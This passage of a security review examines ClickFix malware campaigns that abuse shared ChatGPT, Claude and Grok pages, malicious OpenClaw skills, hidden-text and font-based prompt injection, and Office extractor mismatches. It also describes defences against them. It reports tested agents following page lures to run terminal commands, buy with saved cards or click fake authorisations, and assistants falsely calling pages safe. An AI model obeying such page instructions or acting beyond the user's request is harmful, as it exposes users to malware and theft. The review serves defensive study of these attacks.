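These percentages shouldn't be applied to browsing assistants, though. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people and allowed it to invent facts, whereas an assistant that has misread a page isn't trying to persuade anyone. The questions were also hard, chosen partly because people tended to be unsure of the answers.

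### Reassurances and explanations

In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) had 45 users each judge 12 conversations with help from an AI that checks chats for scams. The users agreed at least partly with 84.8% of the AI's "Not Scam" verdicts and 87.8% of its "Scam" verdicts, so they accepted reassurance about as readily as warnings. But the figures don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and people may have agreed mainly because the AI was usually right.

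A separate group of 100 people without the detector was much more suspicious. Only 49.5% of their judgments about harmless conversations were correct. A "Not Scam" verdict might usefully remove some of this suspicion, but that is dangerous when the verdict is wrong.

Warnings had some effect even on people who didn't believe them. Users chose a safe action after 86.7% of scam warnings, and after 66.7% of the warnings they disagreed with. However, people lose nothing by being careful in a test conversation, but refusing to run a real command may mean giving up the film or program they wanted.

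Participants' average trust in AI safety advice also rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 during the session. The study had no control group, and no participant's rating fell on any of the four attitudes measured. Adnan and colleagues find this suspicious and think some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

An assistant can also mention the right warning signs and then explain them away. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people scam messages with AI-written explanations. Some explanations described a threat to suspend a bank account as a common phishing tactic, while others described it as a routine security procedure. When the explanations drew on evidence from a scam detector, playing down the risk lowered their average helpfulness rating from 4.27 to 3.00 out of 5. The rating for how well they used evidence from the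 message fell only from 3.89 to 3.66, which was not statistically significant.

This suggests that a misleading answer can seem well supported because it quotes the page. But the study may underestimate the danger, because one of its questions asked how well the explanation helped people understand why the message was risky, which revealed that it was risky. Someone asking an assistant whether a page is safe doesn't have that hint. The study also measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the explanations.

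### A real ChatGPT page with an attacker's instructions

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an AMOS infostealer infection on a customer's Mac. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the victim had searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac, clicked on a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results, and followed its numbered steps for opening Terminal and running a command. Huntress had expected to find a phishing email or a fake installer.

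The page was a real ChatGPT conversation on OpenAI's website. ChatGPT lets users publish conversations at a public address, and an attacker had published one that ended in a malicious command. Huntress found a near-identical conversation on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and got similar results when it reworded the search.

Huntress lists five layers of trust that the attack exploited. None of them was a good reason to run the command:

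| Layer | Why people trust it | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Google showed the conversation above the ordinary results | A high position doesn't mean Google has tested the advice |
| Platform | The address belonged to the real ChatGPT website | Any user can publish a conversation there |
| Format | It had the numbered steps and neat command box of an ordinary ChatGPT answer | An attacker can steer ChatGPT into writing the answer |
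| Content | People do use Terminal to maintain a Mac | This particular command installed malware |
| Behaviour | People often paste commands from help sites and AI chats | Doing it safely before reveals nothing about a new command |

These five layers are the analysts' interpretation. Huntress doesn't quote the victim, so it isn't clear which layer mattered most, or whether the victim noticed that the conversation was someone else's.

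The command was visible, but its web address was encoded, so an ordinary user couldn't tell where it led. According to the surrounding text, the command "safely removes" files and doesn't touch personal data. The command downloaded a script that asked for the Mac's password, checked it silently and used it to take full control of the computer. The malware then looked for two cryptocurrency wallet programs and replaced any it found with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase.

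The attackers didn't need to hide anything from an AI, because the victim never asked one to check the command. ChatGPT's role in the attack was over before the victim arrived. If the victim had pasted the command into a new chat, there is a fair chance the assistant would have objected, as ChatGPT did when Kaspersky asked it about the fake Atlas guide.

That guide used the same method. Kaspersky explains that the attackers had removed their earlier prompts, so visitors could see only part of the conversation that had produced the guide. A line above it said the page was a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user, but someone new to chatbots might not have understood why that mattered.

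Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi, in *New AMOS infection vector highlights risks around AI adoption*, describe another infection, which their employer, the consultancy Kroll, investigated. The victim wanted to fix the sound on a Mac, and the browser history showed a visit to a ChatGPT conversation that offered a command to fix it. When the investigators tried to recreate the conversation, ChatGPT refused, gave a safety message and said it would never normally give such an answer. That claim is weak evidence, since a model has no reliable memory of other conversations. The refusal is better evidence, but it shows only that the investigators' prompt didn't work. The attackers could have used different prompts and deleted them.

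Attackers appear to have paid for at least some of the search positions. Huntress's first report describes search poisoning, the manipulation of a search engine's rankings, but Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon said in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) that the customer had found a sponsored result. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) describes repeating the search and also finding a malicious ChatGPT conversation at the top of Google's sponsored results. Kroll traced its case to a Google advert too. An attacker who can buy the top position doesn't need to spend months building a convincing website.

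### The method in 2026

The attackers soon moved on to other AI companies' websites. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* warned of adverts that led people looking for the Claude app to shared conversations on the real Claude website. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes one such case, in which the conversation posed as an Apple Support guide and its Terminal command installed MacSync, which stole the victim's passwords, login sessions and keys for cloud services. As in December, the victim could see the command, and the attackers didn't need to hide anything from an AI. In August, Cato Networks reported a similar campaign that offered OpenAI's coding agent Codex and installed AMOS.

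Some later campaigns didn't ask victims to run a command. In July 2026, people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app reached a page on the real Claude website that pretended to be the app's download page. An attacker had made it as an Artifact, a small page or program that Claude generates and users can publish. The download button led to another website and eventually to SectopRAT, a program for controlling the victim's computer. The page carried Anthropic's standard notice that its content was "user-generated and unverified".

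Huntress says this campaign hit more than 29 organisations, though it doesn't separate infections from attempts that security software stopped. Anthropic had removed the page by 22 July, but removing a published page doesn't shut down the attacker's own server, and Huntress was still seeing incidents in August that involved the same outside website.

At least one campaign also hid its malware from security systems. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a warning from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, describes fake pages that attackers designed and published through ChatGPT's sharing links. The download button led to a site that served malware to chosen visitors and harmless content to security systems. A browsing assistant that fetched the site separately might also have received the harmless content, but the warning doesn't mention this happening.

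### When the AI recommends the malware

In all these campaigns, the AI company's name made an attacker's page look trustworthy. In February 2026, an AI feature recommended malware to a user directly. According to Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!*, the user searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and Bing's AI suggested a page that attackers had recently created on GitHub, a website where programmers publish software. The user downloaded and ran the installer there, which contained several infostealers and a program that let attackers route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. An attacker with a stolen password could then log in from what looked like the owner's own connection.

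Huntress thinks that putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's AI results, so the attackers didn't need hidden instructions. The page had a plausible name, and most of its visible code came from a genuine Cloudflare project. The malicious program was in a separate compressed file and had nothing to do with that code. An AI that judged the page by its description and code would have found little wrong with it, much as the assistants in LayerX's test found only fan fiction. But Huntress doesn't report what Bing's AI had read.

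The same page told Mac users to run a one-line command that fetched a program from an unrelated account, which Huntress calls a major red flag. An assistant might have noticed this if asked specifically about the Mac instructions. IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026) also covers the case, but it draws on Huntress and doesn't independently confirm what Bing recommended.

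### Skills that gave an agent a fake requirement

Attackers also wrote instructions for the agent itself. Many of OpenClaw's add-on skills come from an online marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Trend Micro, a security company, reported finding 39 skills whose instructions required the agent to install another program first. The program didn't exist as described. The agent would visit a website for installation instructions and find an encoded command that downloaded AMOS.

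The outcome depended on the model running the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped. GPT-4o either installed the fake program silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. These prompts came from the user's own agent and presented the attacker's request as an ordinary step in setting up a skill.

This was not a fair comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic, because GPT-4o was nearly two years old when Trend Micro published its report and Opus 4.5 was about three months old. Trend Micro doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate for either model. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the result is mainly evidence that an agent could pass on the request and that a better model could refuse.

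The false requirement was in the skill's instruction file, where the agent and any user who opened the file could read it. A user who only talked to the agent might never have seen it. The command was encoded, which hid its purpose from a casual reader, but a capable model could decode it. The attack used no concealed text or special font.

The user still had several chances to stop the attack. macOS's security check rejected the malware that Trend Micro examined. If the user carried on, a fake window asked for the Mac's password, and then another prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the macOS file manager. Some OpenClaw users would already have granted that permission. Trend Micro doesn't name a victim or say how many people, if any, went through all these steps.

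ClawHub later added automated checks, but malicious skills still got through. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five that the marketplace hadn't blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders on Macs and sent the agent to a page with a Terminal command that downloaded an infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit gave one of the two a "Pass".

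Another skill had its malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, returned a clean verdict. Here an incomplete reading led to a favourable verdict, but from scanning software rather than an AI assistant. Unit 42 doesn't describe anyone who installed the skill because of that verdict.

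### Forcepoint's claim about hidden text

The security company Forcepoint makes the most direct claim that criminals have used hidden text against browsing assistants. In *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors*, Kumar says its researchers found white text on white backgrounds and invisible characters in live ClickFix pages. Kumar says this text was meant for AI models and could make their summaries include links or parts of a command. If so, criminals were already trying something close to the attack CloudSEK had demonstrated.

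The published evidence is much weaker than the claim. Kumar's main example is a page imitating the travel site Booking.com, and the steps described are those of an ordinary fake CAPTCHA. Kumar says that pages of this kind also contain invisible material for summarisers or automated scanners, but the example includes none, and Kumar doesn't reproduce any elsewhere or show a summary that a live page altered. The only altered summaries came from Forcepoint's own simulations.

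Hidden text on a malicious page could also be meant to get past security filters, as scrambled text was on older phishing pages. Kumar mentions this use too. Invisible characters alone are therefore not enough to show that someone was trying to influence a summary. Readable instructions telling an AI to include a command would be much better evidence.

The claim is plausible. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues found thousands of hidden instructions for AI on ordinary websites, and an attacker could add one to a ClickFix page with little effort. Forcepoint may well have seen what Kumar describes. But the post also attributes tests of such methods to APT28 and Lazarus, hacking groups linked to Russia and North Korea, without giving details that others could check. It is reasonable to treat these observations as an unconfirmed lead until someone publishes a saved page with its hidden text.

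In the post, Kumar says the attacks Forcepoint observed still needed a person to click, paste or open something, and doesn't identify anyone who did so because of an AI summary.

### Has a "safe" verdict misled anyone?

No published report appears to identify a victim who asked an assistant about a page or command, was told it was safe, and then ran the command. There also seems to be no confirmed victim of an assistant's summary that repeated hidden ClickFix instructions. LayerX and CloudSEK got such answers only in tests.

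The Huntress case from December 2025 comes close, because the victim ran a command after reading a ChatGPT conversation that falsely described it as safe. But the attacker had arranged for ChatGPT to say so, and the victim hadn't asked for the command to be checked. The Bing user received a bad recommendation directly from an AI, but it was a link to a download, not an assessment of a command.

The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that such cases are rare. To confirm one, an investigator would need the page, the user's question, the assistant's answer and proof that the command ran afterwards. Security software records that the command ran. A browser's history may show a visit to a shared conversation, as it did in Kroll's case, but it wouldn't normally contain a question typed into an assistant's side panel. The victim might not mention the question either, especially if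 the page alone seems to explain the infection.

Very few people may also ask an assistant about these pages. ClickFix was infecting computers long before browsing assistants became common, and someone suspicious enough to consult an assistant may just leave the page instead. An attacker who already gets enough victims from fake CAPTCHAs has little reason to build a special font or keep rewriting hidden text until it works. This could change if assistants become good at catching ordinary ClickFix pages.

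Incident reports also leave out the people an assistant protected. Someone who pastes a suspicious command into a chat, gets a warning and closes the page doesn't become a case for Huntress or Kroll. To tell whether assistants prevent more infections than they cause, researchers would need to know how many people ask about malicious commands, what the assistants answer, and what those people do next.

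## Letting the assistant see the page as the user does

One way to reduce false reassurance is to make sure the assistant receives the same page as the user. After its font test, LayerX recommended scanning for hidden text, comparing the page source with the rendered page, and inspecting fonts. Software could also remove any hidden text that the scan finds. If each measure worked as intended, it would have these results:

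| Page | Remove hidden text | Compare source with screen | Inspect fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX's font page | Leaves only gibberish | Finds instructions missing from the source | Finds the swapped letters |
| CloudSEK's page of hidden steps | Removes the steps | Finds instructions missing from the screen | Finds nothing |
| Fake CAPTCHA with visible instructions | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

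LayerX did not publish a test of any of these checks. The best evidence on their overhead and errors comes from work on PDFs and Office documents.

### Removing text the user cannot see

To remove hidden text, software needs the page's text and its styling. LayerX suggests looking for text that matches its background, is almost transparent, is smaller than five pixels or sits off the screen. The software can then delete this text, or label it as hidden, before the model reads the page. A browser has already calculated sizes, colours and positions to draw the page, so checking them there takes little extra computation. An assistant that only fetches the HTML would have to calculate them itself.

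On LayerX's page, the assistant would still be unable to read the command, but it would no longer have a harmless story to describe, which might stop it from calling the page safe.

Legitimate pages also hide text. A search button that shows only a magnifying glass may have a hidden label for screen readers, without which an agent may not know what the button does. A shop may keep its refund policy, which users may well ask about, in a collapsed section. Marking hidden text as hidden instead of removing it keeps this information available, but the model then has to take the marking into account.

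Filters also miss many tricks. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a program that extracts text from PDFs and has built-in filters for hidden instructions. It blocked 3 of their 11 hidden-text tricks. The filters had no effect on tricks that changed the meaning of visible text, since there was no hidden text to remove.

Colour is especially hard to handle. White text is invisible on a white page but readable on a dark one, so the software has to check what is behind each word. If the background is a photograph, the style rules alone won't show whether the text is readable.

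### Comparing the source with the screen

A more thorough check extracts the text from the page source, takes screenshots with the page's fonts loaded, and reads them with a character-recognition program or a vision model. It then compares the two texts and reports any passage that appears in only one.

Having the assistant read a page as an image can be slow. Liu and Ming found that rendering an academic paper and reading the images took more than 20 seconds on average, while scanning the file's structure took less than 0.3 seconds. A web page should take less time if the user's browser has already drawn it, but a long page needs several screenshots.

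An assistant should compare the page's source with what appears on the screen whenever a user asks whether a page or command is safe, since that user has a reason to wait. Making the comparison only when the source mentions a terminal or the Run box would save time, but it would skip LayerX's page, where the instructions appeared only on the screen.

A strict comparison of the source with the screenshot would flag almost every page. The source contains menu items and image descriptions that aren't on the screen, while words in photographs and logos may appear only in the screenshot. Adverts can change between the two readings, and character recognition can confuse a letter with a digit.

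LayerX suggests a higher risk score when the two texts differ greatly, or when only the visible text contains instructions to run something. This should cause fewer false alarms, but it could miss small changes, such as the one in Tritium's contract, where only the name of a state differed.

### Inspecting the font

A font checker starts with the font file and the character codes on the page. It can't rely on the font's character table alone, because the table maps codes to glyph numbers, and the same number can stand for different letters in different fonts. The checker therefore has to draw each glyph, recognise the letter it resembles and list the letters that don't match their codes. This should take fairly little computation, since a page uses a limited number of characters and the software can reuse the results on other pages with the same font.

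Ordinary security software doesn't seem to do this. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* tested its altered fonts on 60 antivirus products, and none detected them. The paper suggests that these products look for malicious code and known malware, and rarely include the character recognition needed to check fonts.

Icon fonts are the obvious source of false alarms. Many use character codes reserved for private use, which a checker can handle separately, but some draw icons in place of ordinary letters. Sites that disguise digits to stop programs from copying them would also trigger the check, and ornate lettering might too.

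Liu and Ming tested how often a scanner for their PDF tricks raised false alarms on 4,722 academic papers and 5,000 PDFs from the web. Its font-decoding rules flagged 6.81% of the papers but only 0.24% of the web PDFs. These rules mostly check for missing or incomplete font data, which legitimate software can produce. The rules closest to LayerX's trick, which check for files that declare different text from what they display, flagged only 0.02% of the papers and 0.46% of the web PDFs. A similar check might therefore raise few false alarms on web pages, though icon fonts could raise the rate. The scanner caught all 25 of the researchers' tricks, but they had written its rules with those tricks in mind.

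An assistant that hasn't made these checks can still avoid saying "safe", as LayerX also recommends. This takes almost no computing time, but it leaves more users without a clear answer.

### What happened with Office documents

An Office file stores its text and formatting separately, much as a web page does with HTML and CSS. Word, Excel or PowerPoint combines them for the reader, but AI services often use a program called an extractor to pull out the text. In November 2026, Li published the first systematic study of how the extracted text differs from what the reader sees.

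Li put unique marker words in many of the places where an Office file can hold text, then ran ten widely used text extractors. In 31 of these places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person would normally see. In 19 of the 31, extractors included text the person wouldn't see, such as speaker notes and hidden slides. In the other 12, they missed visible text, such as footers.

Extractors also changed text that both the person and the AI received. Four of the five that handled PowerPoint put text boxes in the wrong order. Six of the seven that handled spreadsheets gave the number stored in a cell instead of the one Excel displayed.

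Li turned these differences into five attacks, and tried each of them ten times on eight AI products in October 2026:

| Attack | What the person sees | What the AI may read | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | A compliance report | The report with a false security certificate added | 65% |
| Missing text | A pump manual with a pressure limit in the footer | The manual without the limit | 58% |
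| Number format | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Text order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
| Joined fragments | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

None of the files contained instructions for the AI, so a filter for prompt injection would have found nothing. An attack succeeded if the AI gave the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy. For each product, at least one of the five attacks succeeded in all ten trials, but Gemini was the only product for which all five did.

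The products tested were four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can write and run programs to examine a file. The attacks succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant and 24% on Claude Code. They succeeded in every trial on Gemini's chat assistant and 22% on Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Claude Code and Antigravity did better because they often unpacked the file and looked at its separate parts.

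Gemini's result is surprising because its web chat had resisted all of Liu and Ming's tricks in short PDFs. Google may have changed the product between the tests, or Gemini may read PDFs as images but extract text from Office files. Neither result is good evidence of how Gemini reads web pages.

To test the models separately from the extractors, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the attacks and asked a simple question about each. All three gave the attacker's answer every time, but they were always right when given text from clean versions of the documents. Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated total against the items on the invoice, but the extractor had inflated those as well, so the more careful reasoning didn't help.

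Looking at the rendered document helped in Notion, an app for notes and documents. All five attacks worked in every trial against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which relied on extracted text. None worked against Grok 4.6, which also had a vision model look at the document.

### Prism and what it could do for web pages

Li's defence, Prism, uses the Office format's rules to work out what a person would see. It collects the text, removes any text the rules hide, converts stored values into displayed ones and puts everything in order. This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for a common extractor.

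The rules don't cover every case. For example, the position of a floating text box can depend on the program that draws the page. In such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs and has a vision model read both versions. If the readings agree, Prism uses that text. Otherwise, it flags the passage as ambiguous.

This second stage takes about 12 seconds, so the half-millisecond figure covers only part of the processing time. Li estimates that about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations would need it.

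Prism defeated all five attacks. Li then made 28 more files using four of the same techniques and gave them to the three models. The models gave the attacker's answer in all 84 tests with ordinary extracted text and in none with Prism's text. When Li used Prism to check 193 harmless documents, it flagged five (2.6%), several of which contained real mismatches, such as text beyond the edge of a slide.

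The results are impressive, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence. Text half a point high also got past Prism's fast stage, and Li hasn't yet tested whether the slow stage would detect it.

Li didn't test web pages either, but notes that HTML has a styling layer that can hide or move text. Prism's basic method should work there too, because CSS also has rules for what appears and where. The job is easier in one respect, because there is no need to compare two rendering programs. The browser has already applied the rules, and only the version on the user's screen matters.

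An assistant that fetches pages itself probably wouldn't be as fast. An Office file arrives more or less complete, but a web page can load scripts and fonts from several servers and change when someone clicks on it. The assistant would have to run a browser to see what the user sees, and the server could still send it a different page from the one the user gets.

Custom fonts would also remain a problem. Prism's fast stage works from character codes, so it would presumably accept the false text in one of Tritium's disguised Word contracts. A web version would need to inspect the font or a screenshot.

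### Seeing the lure and believing it

An assistant can read every word of a fake CAPTCHA and still treat it as real. If it can also use the computer, it may run the malicious command itself.

*AI ClickFix*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a May 2025 demonstration with a computer-use agent, an AI that operates a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, visited a page modelled on real ClickFix scams. It clicked a button that copied a command, opened the terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The instructions were in plain view, so reading the page correctly only helped the agent follow them. The post reports that nearly every variation worked and that refusals were rare, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. The model is also very old by current standards.

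PromptFix, another demonstration from 2025, added hidden text to a fake CAPTCHA. *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes asking Comet to deal with a message supposedly from a doctor's office that linked to blood test results. The user would have seen only a checkbox, and Comet was supposed to stop there and ask for help. The hidden text told Comet that it could complete this check itself, so it clicked and downloaded a file. The file was harmless, and in a real attack someone would probably still have had to open it. Removing hidden text should stop this version, but an attacker could make the same claim in visible text.

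Guardio's other tests used visible scams. In some runs, Comet used the user's saved card details to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In others, it refused or left the user to complete the payment. It also followed a link in an email to a real phishing page and helped fill in the login form. Guardio doesn't give the number of attempts.

A larger study measured how well this kind of persuasion works. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested five open-source web agents on 500 tasks, such as shopping and filling in surveys. The pages tried to get them to download files, grant permissions or reveal personal information, and did so by persuasion instead of the usual prompt injection. They succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and 69.9% of the time when the goal was a malicious download. The type of persuasion made some difference:

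| How the page persuaded the agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Presented the request as part of the task | 76.0% |
| Imitated a trusted person or organisation | 75.8% |
| Offered a reward | 69.8% |
| Claimed that many others had done it | 65.2% |
| Created urgency | 62.6% |

A fake Cloudflare check looks like a necessary step and uses a trusted name, which were the two most effective approaches. Urgency was the least effective on average, although it worked 83% of the time against one agent, Browser Use.

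Wu and colleagues also tested an extra step at the end of a course registration form, varying how the page justified it. The agents completed the step 55.0% of the time with no added persuasion, 78.4% when the page said the step was needed for the course the user wanted, and 48.4% when it named a different course. The agents apparently checked whether the request fitted the task much more than whether it was reasonable.

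These agents all ran on GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, and none was a commercial product. None of the tasks involved a terminal command. The results are better evidence of which lures work than of how often they would work on a current product.

The researchers also built a defence that checks each planned action against the user's task and known facts. It reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% and made tasks take 7.7% longer. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 81.7% to 79.0%. General safety instructions in the agent's prompt did much less to stop the attacks.

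The choice of model matters too. In an example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the same fake pop-up asking for authorisation. Opus recognised it as suspicious and ignored it, while Sonnet clicked "Authorize". In another task, the user asked the agent to run a script from an email to change the look of the terminal, but the script would have stolen login keys. Opus behaved safely in all three runs and Sonnet in none.

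Screenshots can also mislead an agent in ways that text would not. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a page where a button for entering a blog was placed exactly over a hidden payment form. OpenAI's Operator agent clicked the button and submitted the form. The page's code could have revealed the form, so an agent that clicks needs to know about some elements a user can't see. *AgentHijack* (2026) describes an image on a web page that can lead agents reading screenshots to run terminal commands.

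### How AI browsers read and act on pages

AI browsers differ a good deal in what they read and what they will do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven of them in January and February 2026. They asked each one about specially built pages, then asked it to type text into a form. They also told it to do whatever the page instructed:

| Product | Read hidden elements | Read frames from other sites | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
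|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | With permission | With permission |
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | No | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

A frame displays one web page inside another. Embrace The Red notes that attackers often use frames to put a fake CAPTCHA on a legitimate website. Brave, Edge and Firefox might therefore miss the scam and describe only the legitimate page around it. Ignoring frames protects an assistant from instructions inside them, but it can also cause the assistant to falsely reassure the user.

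Comet didn't read the hidden elements in this test, although it had followed hidden instructions in Brave's and Guardio's tests the year before. Perplexity may have changed how Comet reads pages, or the tests may have used different hiding methods.

Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow the page's instructions because of safeguards in their models. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a very simple request, so a more carefully written one might still work. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, the only browser that complied.

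The study mainly examined the same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another. An agent that can read several sites and act on them may get around this rule if an attacker persuades it to. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used Atlas to copy information from one site to another, and they recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports frequent violations of the rule, even without an attack. Limiting the agent reduces this risk but makes it less useful. The University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, said that Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study and the most limited.

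There is still little evidence on how today's products handle ClickFix pages. The newest models may be harder to fool than those in the older demonstrations, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with pop-ups in *ANGLER*. But a product's behaviour also depends on how it reads the page and what it can do, so a good result for the model doesn't show that the product is safe. A useful test would give current products ClickFix pages, some with hidden text or misleading fonts and some with everything visible, and record the products' answers and actions.

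Even an accurate view of a page usually doesn't show the model who wrote each part. Browsers treat anything that an outside script adds to a page as the site's own. On the real pages studied in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), this led the browser to attribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. The paper describes a system called INTACT that records the source of each element by tracking which script created or changed it.

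INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, so the text in an advert can't make it click on something elsewhere. Software outside the model blocks any action that the element doesn't normally allow, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. Iqbal added attacks to 1,091 real pages. With a conventional agent, 73.1% of the attacks got through the planning stage. With INTACT, 12.8% did, and those could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks.

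INTACT could help when a malicious advert puts a fake check on a legitimate site. But it trusts the site's own content, so it isn't designed to protect against a ClickFix page on the attacker's own site. It also leaves the final decision to the user, who may believe the fake check too.

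## Stopping the command before it runs

A user who believes a fake check still has to get the command from the page into a terminal or the Run box. Browsers and operating systems can interrupt that step, and security software can stop the command soon after it starts. These defences do not depend on what an assistant has said about the page.

### Recognising the page

Many browsers compare each address with a blocklist of known malicious ones. Microsoft says its SmartScreen filter warns Edge users when they open a ClickFix page, although some sellers of ClickFix builders promise to get past it. Attackers can also move to new addresses faster than the lists grow. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates suspicious websites. During 28 days in October 2026, the system checked a live stream of web addresses and found 4,042 new scam sites. Each of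 four popular blocklists missed at least 71% of them. Most of the sites were probably other kinds of scam, such as fake shops, so the figure doesn't show how many ClickFix pages the lists miss.

Software can also recognise a page by its appearance. *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that takes a screenshot, extracts the text with character recognition, and gives both to a small model that classifies the page as harmless or malicious. A custom font can't hide the words from the extension. It checks the page again every five seconds and reclassifies it if the image has changed, so it can also check a pop-up that appears after a click.

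The researchers collected 7,149 screenshots of attack pages from 84 campaigns. They set the model to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless pages and tested it on attacks it hadn't seen:

| Test | Attack screenshots | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| New examples, often from familiar campaigns | 500 | Over 99% |
| Ten campaigns, each left out of training in turn | 2,039 | 99.3% |
| Ten new campaigns, collected months later | 137 | 97.8% |

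None of these figures measures how well PP3D detects ClickFix, because ClickFix isn't among the six kinds of attack in the collection. About two-thirds of the screenshots show fake software downloads. King and colleagues also exclude tricks that rely on the keyboard from the scope of their work, though the extension might still catch one if the page visibly changes.

The category closest to ClickFix is pages that trick visitors into allowing notifications, some of which show a fake "I'm not a robot" test. Because it had learned this pattern, the model mistakenly flagged a real CAPTCHA page. A version trained on ClickFix would face the same difficulty, since a copy of Cloudflare's check can look just like the original until the pasting instructions appear.

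If one page in 10,000 were an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate would also mean about 100 false alarms for every attack the extension caught. The extension reduces that number by automatically treating the 100,000 most popular sites as safe, but those sites presumably include the ChatGPT and Claude websites, where attackers have published malicious instructions.

Chrome does something similar, at least for people who turn on its Enhanced Protection setting. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model now checks for fake antivirus and browser-update pages as well as tech support scams. Gemini analyzes which brand the page represents and the page's purpose, and Google combines this analysis with the site's reputation. Google says it sends the page's text for analysis only when there are already strong signs of a scam. If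 Gemini receives only the text, a font like LayerX's could mislead it too.

Google also says Enhanced Protection makes people ten times safer from scams than the standard setting. It bases this claim on the average number of warnings that users of each setting see, which is a poor measure of how many people avoided harm.

### Between the page and the clipboard

ClickFix pages usually put the command on the clipboard themselves. Since July 2026, Opera's Paste Protect feature has checked anything a user or website copies in the browser for patterns common in malicious Windows, macOS and Linux commands. If it finds one, it shows a warning and keeps the command off the clipboard. Opera (2026) says the feature is on by default and runs the check on the user's own computer.

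The user can override the block by holding a button for more than five seconds. This gives them time to reconsider, but a deceptive page could include holding the button in its instructions. A user can also permanently allow copying from a trusted site. Opera gives GitHub as an example for developers, which seems risky because attackers publish there too, as they did with the fake OpenClaw installer.

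Chrome added its own check in October 2026. When someone with Enhanced Protection copies a suspicious command, Chrome removes personal information and sends the rest of the copied text to Google's Safe Browsing service, which determines whether the user gets a warning. Checking the command on a server lets Google use information about newly discovered attacks. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, calls Chrome's scam protection both better and "more intrusive". *Chrome ganha defesa contra o golpe ClickFix, mas tens de a ativar* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that the protection is off by default, and people who change their security settings are probably not the ones who need it most.

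Malwarebytes offers a free browser extension, Browser Guard, that warns when a site tries to copy something to the clipboard. It also adds text to what the site copied, so that a malicious command won't work if the user pastes it anyway.

No detection or false-alarm rates for these three tools seem to be public. The tools also do nothing about a command that the user types by hand, as instructed on LayerX's page.

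### When the user pastes

The program that receives the text can ask for confirmation too. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), a post by a Microsoft Defender employee, describes how browsers dealt with an older version of this problem. Around 2011, scammers were taking over Facebook accounts by getting people to paste code into the address bar. Browsers began removing the prefix that made such code run, and Chrome and Firefox now block pasting into their developer tools by default. These measures inconvenience few people because hardly anyone pastes code in those places. Pasting into a terminal is much more common, and the post estimates that pasting is harmless 99.99% of the time.

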